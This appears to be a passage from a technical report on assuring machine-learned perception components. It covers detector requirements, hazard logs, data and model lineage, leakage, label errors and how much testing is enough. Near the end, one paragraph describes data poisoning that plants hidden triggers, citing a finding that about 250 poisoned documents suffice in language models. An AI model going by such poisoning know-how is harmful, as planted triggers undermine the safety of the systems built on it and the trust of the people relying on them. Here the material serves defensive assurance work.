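- Hazardous behaviour: the car follows its lane too fast to stop in time.
- Safety goal: prevent collisions with vulnerable road users.
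- Insufficiency: the car cannot predict what a hidden pedestrian will do, because nobody specified that parts of the scene may be hidden.
- Triggering condition: a pedestrian is in a hidden area.
- Requirement on the data: the training set must contain labelled hidden areas.

This search finds only the conditions that somebody thinks of, and engineers have to test each one separately. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied a lidar detector that discards uncertain detections of cars. They set the cut-off in clear weather so that, on average, at most 10% of the detections kept in a frame would be wrong. The measured figure was 9% in clear scenes and 17% in rain. A common summary score for how well the detector's uncertainty separates right from wrong detections did not fall in the rain, so anyone who watched only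 that score would have missed the rise in errors.

The rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the whole cause. Frames from one recording are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, they had too little data to tell whether the detector met the limit in rain.

### The stop-sign requirements

Nolte and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability from the vehicle's safety down to the model but gives no specific method for it. The AMLAS stop-sign example is one of the few published attempts to trace vehicle safety to a numerical requirement on the model. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, repeats the example under ISO/PAS 8800.

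The engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide that number by the number of signs the car will meet in those miles to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Because the detector sees each sign in many frames, they then work out in how many of them it must detect the sign. They use the car's top speed and worst-case braking to set the distance within which the detector must meet this requirement. Paterson and colleagues arrive at their three requirements: detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres, false signs in fewer than 1% of frames, and position within 1.2 metres.

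They do not publish the arithmetic, but a rough calculation shows that the distance is tight. A car travelling at 20 metres a second (45 mph) and braking gently at 3 m/s² needs 67 metres to stop. That leaves 13 of the 80 metres, or about 20 frames at 30 frames a second, to recognise the sign.

Even the wording of a requirement needs care. In Hawkins's version, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" when no sign exists. This presumably means that the component must report no stop sign in more than 99% of such frames, but a developer could also read the requirement as forbidding only false detections that the model reports with more than 99% confidence.

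Both documents then replace the three requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. To calculate this score, a tester first decides which of the detector's boxes count as correct. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the detector's box shares with the hand-drawn box, divided by the total area that the two cover. A common threshold is 0.5. The detector attaches a confidence value to each box, and the tester lowers the confidence cut-off step by step, calculating two figures each time:

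- precision = correct detections ÷ all detections
- recall = correct detections ÷ all signs present

Plotting precision p against recall r gives a curve, and the average precision (AP) is the area under it:

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Mean average precision is the mean of AP over all object classes and, in some benchmarks, over several IoU thresholds. When stop signs are the only class and there is one threshold, it equals AP.

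A detector can pass this requirement and still break the 95% rule. For example, one might never report a false sign but find only 92% of the real ones, however low the cut-off. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.92 and counts as 0 beyond it, so its AP is 0.92. It passes, yet it misses 8% of frames when the safety requirement allows 5%. Raising the pass mark to 0.95 would exclude this detector, because AP cannot exceed the highest recall that a detector reaches. But AP summarises every possible cut-off, and the car runs at only one. If that cut-off is too high, even a detector with an excellent AP will miss many signs.

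The score is no better as a check on false detections, because precision depends on the share of test frames that contain a sign. A detector that finds 95% of signs and reports a false one in 1% of empty frames has a precision of 0.99 if half the test frames contain a sign. Its precision drops to 0.49 if only one frame in a hundred does, which is closer to real driving.

Position is harder still because IoU compares boxes in an image, while the safety requirement is in metres. With a typical wide-angle camera, a sign 75 centimetres across is only about nine pixels wide at 80 metres. If the detector's box is one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall, the IoU is still about 0.8, but a distance estimate based on the sign's apparent size will be wrong by nearly 8 metres. The car would need a map, a lidar or a second camera to come within 1.2 metres, and an assessor can't evaluate those from the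 detector's score.

Paterson and colleagues do ask developers to justify the 0.90 IoU threshold. They propose calculating distances from the video and showing that an IoU below 0.90 also violates the distance requirement. Developers need to show instead that meeting the threshold ensures the distance requirement is met, because a detector could still reach 0.90 and violate that requirement.

Even the 95% requirement does not specify how the misses are spread across frames. If a detector misses 5% of frames independently, its chance of missing ten given frames in a row is 0.05¹⁰, about one in ten trillion. If the misses are fully correlated, so that it sees a given sign in every frame or in none, the chance is 5%. Both detectors meet the requirement, but a vehicle using the second drives past one stop sign in twenty. Real detectors fall somewhere in between, and their misses tend to be correlated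 because successive frames of the same faded sign look much alike.

Paterson and colleagues themselves write that a single value can rarely define a safe threshold. It would be safer to set separate requirements for the number of missed signs (not frames), recall at the cut-off the car will use, false signs per hour of ordinary driving, and position error in metres.

### From an aircraft hazard to a recall target

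*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows every step from a hazard to a target for the model. The system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect No Entry signs and warn the crew before they enter a restricted area. The pilots remain the main protection, so the safety assessment rates a failed alert as minor and allows it a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Assuming two signs in an average flight, Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

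Aviation practice assigns failure probabilities to hardware but relies on rigorous development for software, so assigning a failure probability to a neural network is a departure. Pai justifies it by arguing that although a fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image, the images it receives vary at random, so its wrong answers have a long-run frequency.

At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres in the 3 seconds that the pilot takes to react, and about 20 more while braking. The system has to start detecting at 85 metres, which leaves roughly 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. It works with a sequence of 12 images and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least 6 of them, so it fails if it misses 7 or more. If every image has the same miss probability p and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is:

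P(failure) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images the detector misses. The chance of failure reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, where the chance of failure is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The developers therefore have to show a recall of at least 0.9 in testing.

The measured miss rate could differ from the true one by chance. Pai sets the tolerance ε to half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and accepts a probability δ of 0.001 that the error exceeds ε. A general inequality then gives the required number of independent samples as n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²), or at least 26,393.

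The derivation also corrects Dmitriev and colleagues' earlier study of the same system (2024), which accepted a miss probability of 0.19 and confirmation from 5 images. By the formula above, that design fails with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice Pai's limit. Their fault tree also treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function, although an alert can be missing while every part is running.

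Pai admits that successive images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements as long as nobody uses the assumption to verify them. This defence is only partly convincing. Suppose glare hides one sign in a hundred in every image, and the detector misses the other signs in 9% of images. Its overall miss rate is still about 10%, so it meets the recall target. But it fails to confirm at least 1% of signs, which is fifty times the limit.

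Testers would catch this if they also checked the top requirement directly, on whole approaches to a sign, as Pai's rule about verification implies. To show a failure rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. Developers can therefore use the recall target as a design figure, but it cannot replace that test. Pai also leaves false alerts for later work and accepts that leaving them out makes the present requirements too optimistic.

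### The hazard log

The hazard log keeps these decisions together for as long as the system is in use. One widely used list of its fields comes from the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, whose current edition is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The standard applies to all kinds of systems, with or without learned components. The first eight rows below are its fields, as reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 2 Identify and Document Hazards*. The last three rows are additions that a learned component needs. The example entry is invented.

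| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Car enters a junction at speed, past a stop sign |
| Associated mishaps | Collision with crossing traffic or a pedestrian; none so far |
| Risk assessments | Initial: high. Target: medium. Test drives with a safety driver: serious |
| Measures identified | Map of known signs; second detector; lower speed near junctions; more training images with low sun |
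| Measures selected | Map of known signs; more training images with low sun |
| Status | Open |
| Verification of risk reduction | Recall of 0.96 at the car's cut-off; test of whole approaches in low sun still to do |
| Risk acceptances | Test drives only, on listed routes; signed and dated |
| Model and data versions | Detector 3.2, data set 14, camera type B |
| Causes and linked requirements | Long runs of missed frames in low sun; limit on missed signs; requirement for low-sun images |
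| Reopen if | Anyone changes the model, camera, map supplier or routes; field data show a sign missed in ten successive frames |

The entry has to stay open even though the recall figure looks good, because the evidence does not yet cover the cause the engineers identified. To close it, somebody has to decide that the evidence shows the measures work, and somebody has to accept the remaining risk. Developers should not make either decision about their own model.

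In the US military, the level of a risk determines who may accept it. According to slides published by the NDIA, a defence industry association, the programme manager may accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, and high risks to the head of acquisition for the relevant branch of the forces. A representative of the users must also agree to any serious or high risk. All these approvals must be in place before anyone is exposed to the hazard. These rules don't bind carmakers, but a carmaker can likewise require more senior approval for larger remaining risks.

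An acceptance is valid only for a given configuration and environment. The standard's list of changes that a programme should watch for, quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 8 Manage Life-Cycle Risk*, includes new interfaces, users, hardware, software and missions, as well as new accident data. If experience with similar systems shows that a known risk is higher or lower than people thought, the responsible official must accept the revised risk afresh, according to the passage quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*.

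Retraining a learned component should count as a software change even if the code is unchanged, because the new weights may miss different signs. A move to a city with older, more faded signs should also reopen the entry, even if the model is the same. A test result showing that the model can do less than expected should reopen it too. Hawkins notes that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report to the vehicle's safety team when a model meets its requirements for only part of its intended inputs. If the sign detector works only when the sun is well above the horizon, the vehicle team has to add another safeguard or keep the car off the road at dawn and dusk.

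## How can an assessor check which data and training produced the deployed model?

The hazard log entry for the stop sign lists "Detector 3.2, data set 14, camera type B" with a recall of 0.96. That figure supports the safety case only if it was measured on the model file now running in the car and the test images were new to the detector. An assessor can't check either condition from the weights, which contain no readable record of their origin. The assessor has to reconstruct the model's history from records, then check those records against the files.

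Data lineage covers the source of each recording, the collection conditions, the labelling, the cleaning and the split into training and test sets. Model lineage covers the version of the training code, the settings, the random seed (a number that fixes the program's random choices, such as the order of the images), the starting model and the conversion for the target hardware. Engineers need separate records because either can change without the other. They may train forty models on one data set, or correct 200 labels and rerun the same code.

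### From a raw recording to the file in the car

An invented chain for Detector 3.2 might run as follows, from top to bottom.

| Step | Result | What the record should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Record a drive | Recording 0412 | Camera type and settings, car, route, date, weather |
| Select and clean | 1,900 frames | Selection rule, script version, deleted frames and reasons |
| Label | 2,300 boxes | Instructions to labellers, who drew each box, corrections |
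| Split | Training and verification lists of data set 14 | The rule (here, whole routes stay together) and both lists |
| Choose a starting model | Weights of a truck's detector | Supplier, version, what the supplier discloses about its data |
| Train | 40 candidates | Code version, settings, seed, libraries, hardware |
| Select | Candidate 17 | Internal test results and the reason for the choice |
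| Convert | Detector 3.2 | Conversion tool, its version, numerical precision |
| Install | File in the car | Car's software version, confidence cut-off |

The chain starts with both the recording and the truck's detector, and another company usually holds the detector's history. A gap early in the chain weakens everything after it. For example, if nobody logged the frames deleted during cleaning, the assessor can't tell whether they were the blurred, rainy images that would have been hardest for the detector.

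### Hashes and signatures

The assessor first checks that the files are the ones the records describe, by recalculating the cryptographic hash of every file in the chain and comparing it with the log. The SHA-256 algorithm turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, which serves as a fingerprint of the file. Changing one pixel or one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one.

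A hash alone doesn't show who wrote it, and someone who can swap the model can often edit the log as well. The developer can solve this with a digital signature, which is made with a private key and which anyone can check with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format in which one signature covers a list of hashes for all the files that belong together, such as weights, configuration and data sets. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing does not alter the model.

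Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how its open-source signing service avoids long-lived private keys, which can leak. The training program obtains a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model, and the service stores the signature and certificate in a transparency log. If an employee signs a rogue model in the company's name, the company can find the entry in the log.

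A valid signature shows that the file is the one the developer signed. It is not evidence of the model's quality, because a detector trained on the wrong data set can also have a valid signature.

### Rerunning part of the pipeline

The assessor can repeat some of the logged steps to test whether they produced the logged files. Selecting frames, resizing them and splitting them by a fixed rule should give identical files, and so identical hashes, every time.

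Retraining a model on the same data with the same code seldom reproduces exactly the same weights. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs, and a different order can change the rounding. Over many training steps, these small differences can grow into different weights. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, fixed their random seeds but still warn that their hardware does not guarantee bit-for-bit repetition. A mismatch between the hashes of the retrained and deployed models is therefore weak evidence that the training record is false. The assessor can retrain with several seeds and check whether the deployed model's scores fall within the range of the retrained models' scores.

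Repeating the training with new random seeds also exposes lucky results. In Li and Oluwadare's first runs, the network DenseNet121 beat ResNet50 under one way of dividing the data and lost to it under another, but this reversal did not recur with new seeds. If a development log justifies choosing candidate 17 over candidate 16 by a small margin, both need to be retrained with new seeds to check whether the margin holds.

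Full retraining can take a lot of computation, but an assessor has options that take less. If the developers saved the model's state at intervals, the assessor can repeat the training between two saved states. If they saved every prediction, the assessor can recalculate the scores without running the model. Li and Oluwadare verified 200 numerical and integrity conditions this way.

### Shared scenes and shared patients

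Leakage means that information from the test data has reached the training data. It often comes from a split that looks harmless. An engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) had pooled the images from all the company's vehicles and divided them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. With video, this can put one frame in the training set and another, taken a fraction of a second later, in the validation set. Another participant noticed the problem because the model did unexpectedly well in scenarios where the team had little data.

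Matching hashes will not find such pairs, because neighbouring frames are different files. Li and Oluwadare measured how such pairs can affect a score. They used 3,064 brain scan images, or slices, from 233 recorded patients with three types of tumour, and hashing found no duplicates. They trained four networks under two arrangements, each of which divided the images into five parts and used each part in turn as the test set. One arrangement kept all of a patient's slices in the same part. The other assigned slices at random while keeping the size and tumour mix of each part the same, and this spread 224 of the 233 patients over several parts.

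The random arrangement raised balanced accuracy (the average recall over the three tumour types) by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points. For ResNet50 it rose from 93.9% to 98.2%, which removed about 70% of the apparent errors. The average gap between the network's confidence and its actual accuracy also shrank, from 3.2 points to 0.3. This smaller gap would mislead anyone planning to let doctors rely on the confidence values.

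Li and Oluwadare could not establish why. They held the test slices fixed and added training slices either from the same patients or from other patients with the same tumour, but only one of five planned comparisons was statistically significant. The networks may have learned a patient's anatomy or the scanner's settings. An assessor can reject the random split without knowing which, because a new hospital will have both new patients and new scanners.

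Separating the data by patient also requires knowing which scans belong to the same person. Some identifiers in this collection differ only by a letter at the end. If the letter marks a second scan of the same person, 16 groups of these identifiers, with 734 slices, are split across parts of the data that were supposed to have no patients in common. The collection's author advised treating the identifiers as different people, but the original hospital files were not available to confirm this.

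Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, audited a popular collection that reuses these scans. Of its 1,600 official test images, 460 had a near-identical copy in the training set. Among the test images they could trace to the original release, 95.5% came from patients who also appeared in the training set. Removing the 460 images lowered balanced accuracy by only 0.9 points on average across nine network designs. This small drop doesn't show that the leakage was harmless, because the remaining test images still include patients from the training set, and the new score therefore doesn't measure performance on new patients.

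In their third check, which any assessor could easily repeat, they trained a simple program on file properties alone, such as image dimensions and file size. It separated tumour from no-tumour files with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%, because the collection's makers had merged sources with different mixes of diagnoses. The networks don't receive file sizes, but the pixels they receive may contain traces of the same sources.

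Tools that search for similar images need testing too. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the use of perceptual hashes, which stay similar when two images look similar. Vangala and colleagues tried a common version on chest X-rays that contained no duplicates, and it flagged 93% of the test set. They had better results after shrinking each image to 64 × 64 grey pixels and calculating the correlation between two images a and b:

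ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) ÷ √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Here ā and b̄ are the average brightness of each image. The value is 1 for a perfect match, even if one copy is brighter, and a value of 0.98 or above counted as a duplicate. An assessor should try such a cut-off on data known to be clean before trusting it.

For driving data, where samples were recorded can matter as much as when. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined nuScenes, a public driving data set often used to train networks that map lanes from live sensor data. About 79% of its validation samples and 86% of its test samples lay within five metres of a training sample, so a network could score well by memorising streets from the training data. When the training and evaluation data came from separate areas, some methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision.

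The nuScenes dataset is split by driving sequence, which is reasonable for detecting moving vehicles. The right way to separate training and test data depends on the claim in the safety case. A robotaxi that drives only on streets in its training data can fairly be tested on those streets, using data from other days. A car sold across a continent needs test data from cities absent from its detector's training data.

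### Sampling the labels

Even when training and test data are cleanly separated, the test score is unreliable if the labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. Their program used a trained classifier to estimate how often labellers confuse each pair of classes, then flagged the examples where the classifier's score for another label most exceeded its score for the given one. Five paid reviewers checked each flagged example, except in the two largest collections with many flags, where they checked a random sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five reviewers agreed with it.

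By this measure, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. In ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the program flagged 5,440 of 50,000 validation images, and the reviewers confirmed 2,916 errors. Error rates ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick sketches. These figures are lower bounds because nobody reviewed the examples the program did not flag.

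A label error rate of 3.3% leaves little margin for a 95% accuracy requirement, since even a perfect classifier would score only about 96.7%. Large networks also tend to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes, which the test then marks as correct. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet. But if the share of mislabelled examples in the test set were six percentage points higher, the small ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, and a team that relied on the original labels would deploy the less accurate model.

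An assessor can estimate the label error rate by having independent people relabel a random sample. If they check 300 frames and find no error, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of frames contain one. The sample should consist of whole frames. In the AMLAS example, the team checks the accuracy of the boxes by sampling from the labelled sets, but checking existing boxes can't reveal a stop sign that no one drew a box around. A missing box is the worst kind of label error for a safety case, because the detector then scores higher if it misses the sign.

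### Is the installed file the tested one?

Conversion changes the weights, so the installed file can't have the same hash as the trained model. The assessor should look for the installed file's own hash in the verification report. If the report lists only the trained model's hash, the team tested the model before conversion, not the installed file. This is why Paterson and colleagues require developers to rerun the verification on the car's hardware after conversion.

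The weights also only partly determine the detector's behaviour. The recall of 0.96 holds for one confidence cut-off, which may be stored in a separate configuration file, and one way of resizing the camera image. Raising the cut-off to reduce false alarms changes the detector without changing the weights. It makes sense to sign the files that contain these settings together with the model, have the car check their hashes when it starts, and compare the installed system's outputs on a fixed set of frames with those from the test.

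### What the standard records contain

Three kinds of record supply most of the evidence for these checks. The oldest is dataset documentation, often in the form of a "datasheet", which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. It explains in prose why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and labelled, and which uses it suits. It is the best place to find gaps in the data, such as recordings made only in summer. But it only describes the data, and nothing links it to a particular file unless its author includes the file's hash.

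Model signing ties a statement to a file. The OMS format dates from June 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports its integration into NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in that catalogue since March 2025. Fields for training data sources were still only planned in the June 2025 announcement.

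A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a software product's components. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for an AI version in May. They include the model's hash, version, producer and predecessor models, and each data set's hash, origin, collection method, and cleaning and labelling steps. These are in addition to the contents of an ordinary bill of materials, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July. If researchers find a serious flaw in a public data set, a carmaker with such lists can search them for every detector that depends on that data set.

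| Record | Best use | Main gap | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset documentation | Judging whether the data suit the purpose | Relies on the author's account | Established practice, with no single format |
| Model signature | Showing who released a file and that it is unaltered | Says little about data or training | Working tools, in use at some large suppliers |
| AI bill of materials | Finding which systems share a component | Relies on the author's account; may say "unknown" | Voluntary G7 guidance |

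The G7 list has no separate entry for how the developers split their data, so an assessor who wants to check for leakage still needs the actual lists of files. A bill of materials also doesn't prove that its contents are true. Sharif, in an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, objects that the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage without any cryptographic way to verify it. Under the proposal, each stage of the pipeline would sign a statement that refers to the previous stage. This would make it harder to rewrite the history later, though a developer could still sign a false statement at the start.

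### When the record is right and the data are wrong

Even if every hash matches and every log is accurate, the data may still be unfit because it lacks one of the four properties that AMLAS calls for.

In the stop-sign example, the German images meet the relevance requirement once the team has removed the foreign signs. But Germans drive on the right, so most of the signs are on the opposite side of the road from where a British car will encounter them. The log correctly records the country, but someone has to recognise that the country affects where the signs appear.

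As evidence of the data's completeness, the log can show that the team added synthetic images of heavy rain, but only a comparison with real images can establish whether synthetic rain affects the detector as real rain does.

In this example, accuracy requires each box to enclose the whole stop sign, even if a branch hides part of it. The supporting evidence is that the labellers were trained, but the training described concerns partly hidden vehicles rather than signs. This may be a writing error, but an assessor can find such a mismatch only by comparing the evidence with the requirement.

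Under the balance requirement, the data must include equal numbers of examples of every sign in the Highway Code. This doesn't ensure enough examples of stop signs in low sun, the cause of the hazard in the log.

Both failures, unknown lineage and unsuitable data, were widespread in research on COVID-19 models. Roberts and colleagues (2021) reviewed papers from January to early October 2020 on models for diagnosing the disease, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. According to the University of Cambridge, they found 2,212 studies. Of these, 415 passed a first screening and 62 passed a quality check, but none of the models in those 62 was fit for clinical use.

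Many papers did not identify the source of their data, or tested models on the same data used to train them. Some used what the reviewers called "Frankenstein datasets", public collections that people had merged and changed over time until nobody could reproduce the original results. *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images*, a later analysis of such collections, describes one patient record with 31 images that apparently show different people.

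Better records alone would not have made all of these models reliable. Several training sets took their COVID-19 images from adults and their other images from children, so a model could succeed by telling adults from children, even if hospitals had documented every scan perfectly. Testing on data from elsewhere helps, but *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that it may not be enough, because the same misleading cues can also appear in that data.

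### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 turns much of this into legal duties for providers of high-risk systems. Article 10 requires them to manage the origin, collection, labelling and cleaning of their data and to look for gaps and biases. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the intended purpose, a standard close to that of AMLAS. Technical documentation must describe where the data came from and how the provider used any pretrained model from a third party. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The system must also log events automatically while in use, and the provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

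Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply directly to AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, and in several other kinds of product, such as lifts. They do not apply directly to cars or aircraft, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the rules for those sectors, as EASA's 2025 proposal begins to do for aviation. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, so they are not yet in force. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that companies that follow the voluntary G7 list may find it easier to comply with some of these duties later.

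### Models built on somebody else's training

Many developers start from a large pretrained model and adapt it with a much smaller data set of their own. They can document the adaptation thoroughly and still know almost nothing about the data that shaped most of the weights. The engineers in the AMLAS example, who start from a truck's detector, may not know whether the truck company trained it on the same public images they now use for verification.

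Overlap between training and evaluation images is common. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found it in all five of the image collections it examined that had both kinds. An assessor can run the same kind of search if the pretraining data are public. If they are secret, the best substitute is new verification data recorded after the supplier released the model, since those exact images cannot have been in its training set. The recordings should also come from new places or new patients, because the model may have been trained on earlier images of the same junction or patient.

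Developers can also train a second detector from a different starting model and compare the two under each condition. If only the first detector fails on signs at dusk, for example, they have reason to suspect the weights it inherited from its starting model. The supplier can let an independent auditor inspect its data, or search the data for the developer's test images, without publishing it. The contract should also fix the exact model version. If the model runs on the supplier's servers and the supplier can change it without notice, the assessor has no file to hash, and earlier test results may no longer apply.

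Deliberate poisoning is harder to rule out. An attacker who can add examples to the training data may teach a model a hidden response, such as ignoring any stop sign that bears a certain sticker. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The finding may not carry over to sign detectors, but it is evidence against assuming that a large enough data set dilutes the poison. An assessor who samples a few thousand documents out of many millions is also unlikely to find any of the 250.

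Ordinary tests, even on fresh verification data, won't expose a trigger unless a tester happens to use it. If a component's pretraining data are secret, its developers should therefore assume that a hidden fault may remain and give the model a role in which a map, a second sensor or an independently trained detector can catch its mistakes.

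## How much testing in ordinary and rare conditions is enough?

Testers with clean verification data still have to decide how many trials to run. For ordinary conditions, a simple formula gives the number, which is manageable for one detector but enormous for a whole car. For rare conditions, nobody has a complete list of what to test, so testers have to combine several incomplete methods.

### Trials without a failure

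Suppose a component fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below p needs that chance to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p takes roughly 3/p independent trials without a failure, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 trials. Allowing for a single failure raises it to about 47,400, and the tester has to decide on that allowance before testing starts.

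The 95% means that a component with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a component which passed is good enough also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test, so it may not be 95%.

In *Driving to Safety*, written in 2016 for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

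That figure is a lower bound, because real cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and record about 96 deaths, to estimate its death rate to within 20%. The same hundred cars would take 400 years to drive that far. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to test a claim about injuries.

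| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| A detector misses fewer than 5% of signs | 59 signs |
| Pai's aircraft alert fails on fewer than 2 in 10,000 approaches | About 15,000 approaches |
| A component fails less than once in 10,000 uses | About 30,000 uses |
| A car's rate of reported injuries is below the US rate for 2013 | About 3.9 million miles |
| A car's rate of deaths is below the US rate for 2013 | 275 million miles |

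### What weakens the count

A camera running at 30 frames a second records 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes. A car travelling at 20 metres a second sees each stop sign for the last 80 metres, or 120 frames, so those 30,000 frames show only 250 signs. Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent trials that such clustered data are worth:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per sign and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same sign. If ρ is 0.9, the 30,000 frames carry about as much information as 278 independent ones. A test with no failures then supports a failure rate below about 1%, not below 0.01%.

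Counting whole approaches to a sign avoids most of this. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, accepts that independence can be reasonable to assume when calls on the software are rare and the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. Approaches to different junctions on different days come close to that. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), wrongly assuming independence sometimes makes almost no difference and sometimes produces dangerously optimistic claims. A tester who doubts the assumption can even gain less confidence from a perfect record than from one with some failures, presumably because repeating the same easy test many times would also produce an unbroken run of successes.

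The logs must also be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, nobody can observe whether braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done. Many logs also record that the monitor failed without recording whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who uses such a log cautiously may still make an overly optimistic claim.

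A change of operating domain weakens the count because p is an average over conditions:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each w is the share of driving in one situation, and each p on the right is the failure rate in that situation. Suppose a detector fails once in 100,000 uses in clear weather and once in 1,000 in fog. With the same software, its overall failure rate is about 2 in 100,000 in a city with fog 1% of the time and about 11 in 100,000 in a city with fog 10% of the time.

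A software update changes the failure rates. The formula for n applies to one fixed system, so strictly speaking the mileage count restarts at zero whenever the developers retrain the model. A company that updates its cars every month would need a huge fleet to reach 275 million miles on one version.

### Starting from earlier evidence

Reliability researchers have a partial reply to the RAND calculation. In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini agrees with its conclusion when distance driven without an accident is the only evidence. But developers usually have other evidence, and Bayesian statistics can take it into account.

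Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, with Strigini among them, ask an assessor for only a few beliefs. The main one is a confidence θ that the car already meets a strict target ε, set in their example at a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. They then look for the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that answer. With no deaths so far, the least favourable case puts the whole of θ at the target itself and the rest of the assessor's belief only just above the limit p, where road testing has most trouble ruling it out. To reach 95% confidence that the death rate is below p, the fleet then needs approximately this many miles without a death:

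n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

With p set at the human death rate, an assessor who starts with θ = 0.1 needs 476 million miles of road testing. At θ = 0.5 the requirement is 273 million miles, almost exactly the figure Kalra and Paddock calculated at RAND, and at θ = 0.9 it is 69 million, a quarter of their figure. An assessor who starts with θ = 0.95 needs no road testing.

The saving therefore comes entirely from the prior confidence, and somebody has to justify being 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver before it has driven anywhere. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple safety mechanisms around the learned components, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, and on the record of earlier systems that passed similar verification. That could work for an emergency stop that uses no machine learning. If safety depends on a learned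 pedestrian detector, it is much harder to see where the confidence would come from.

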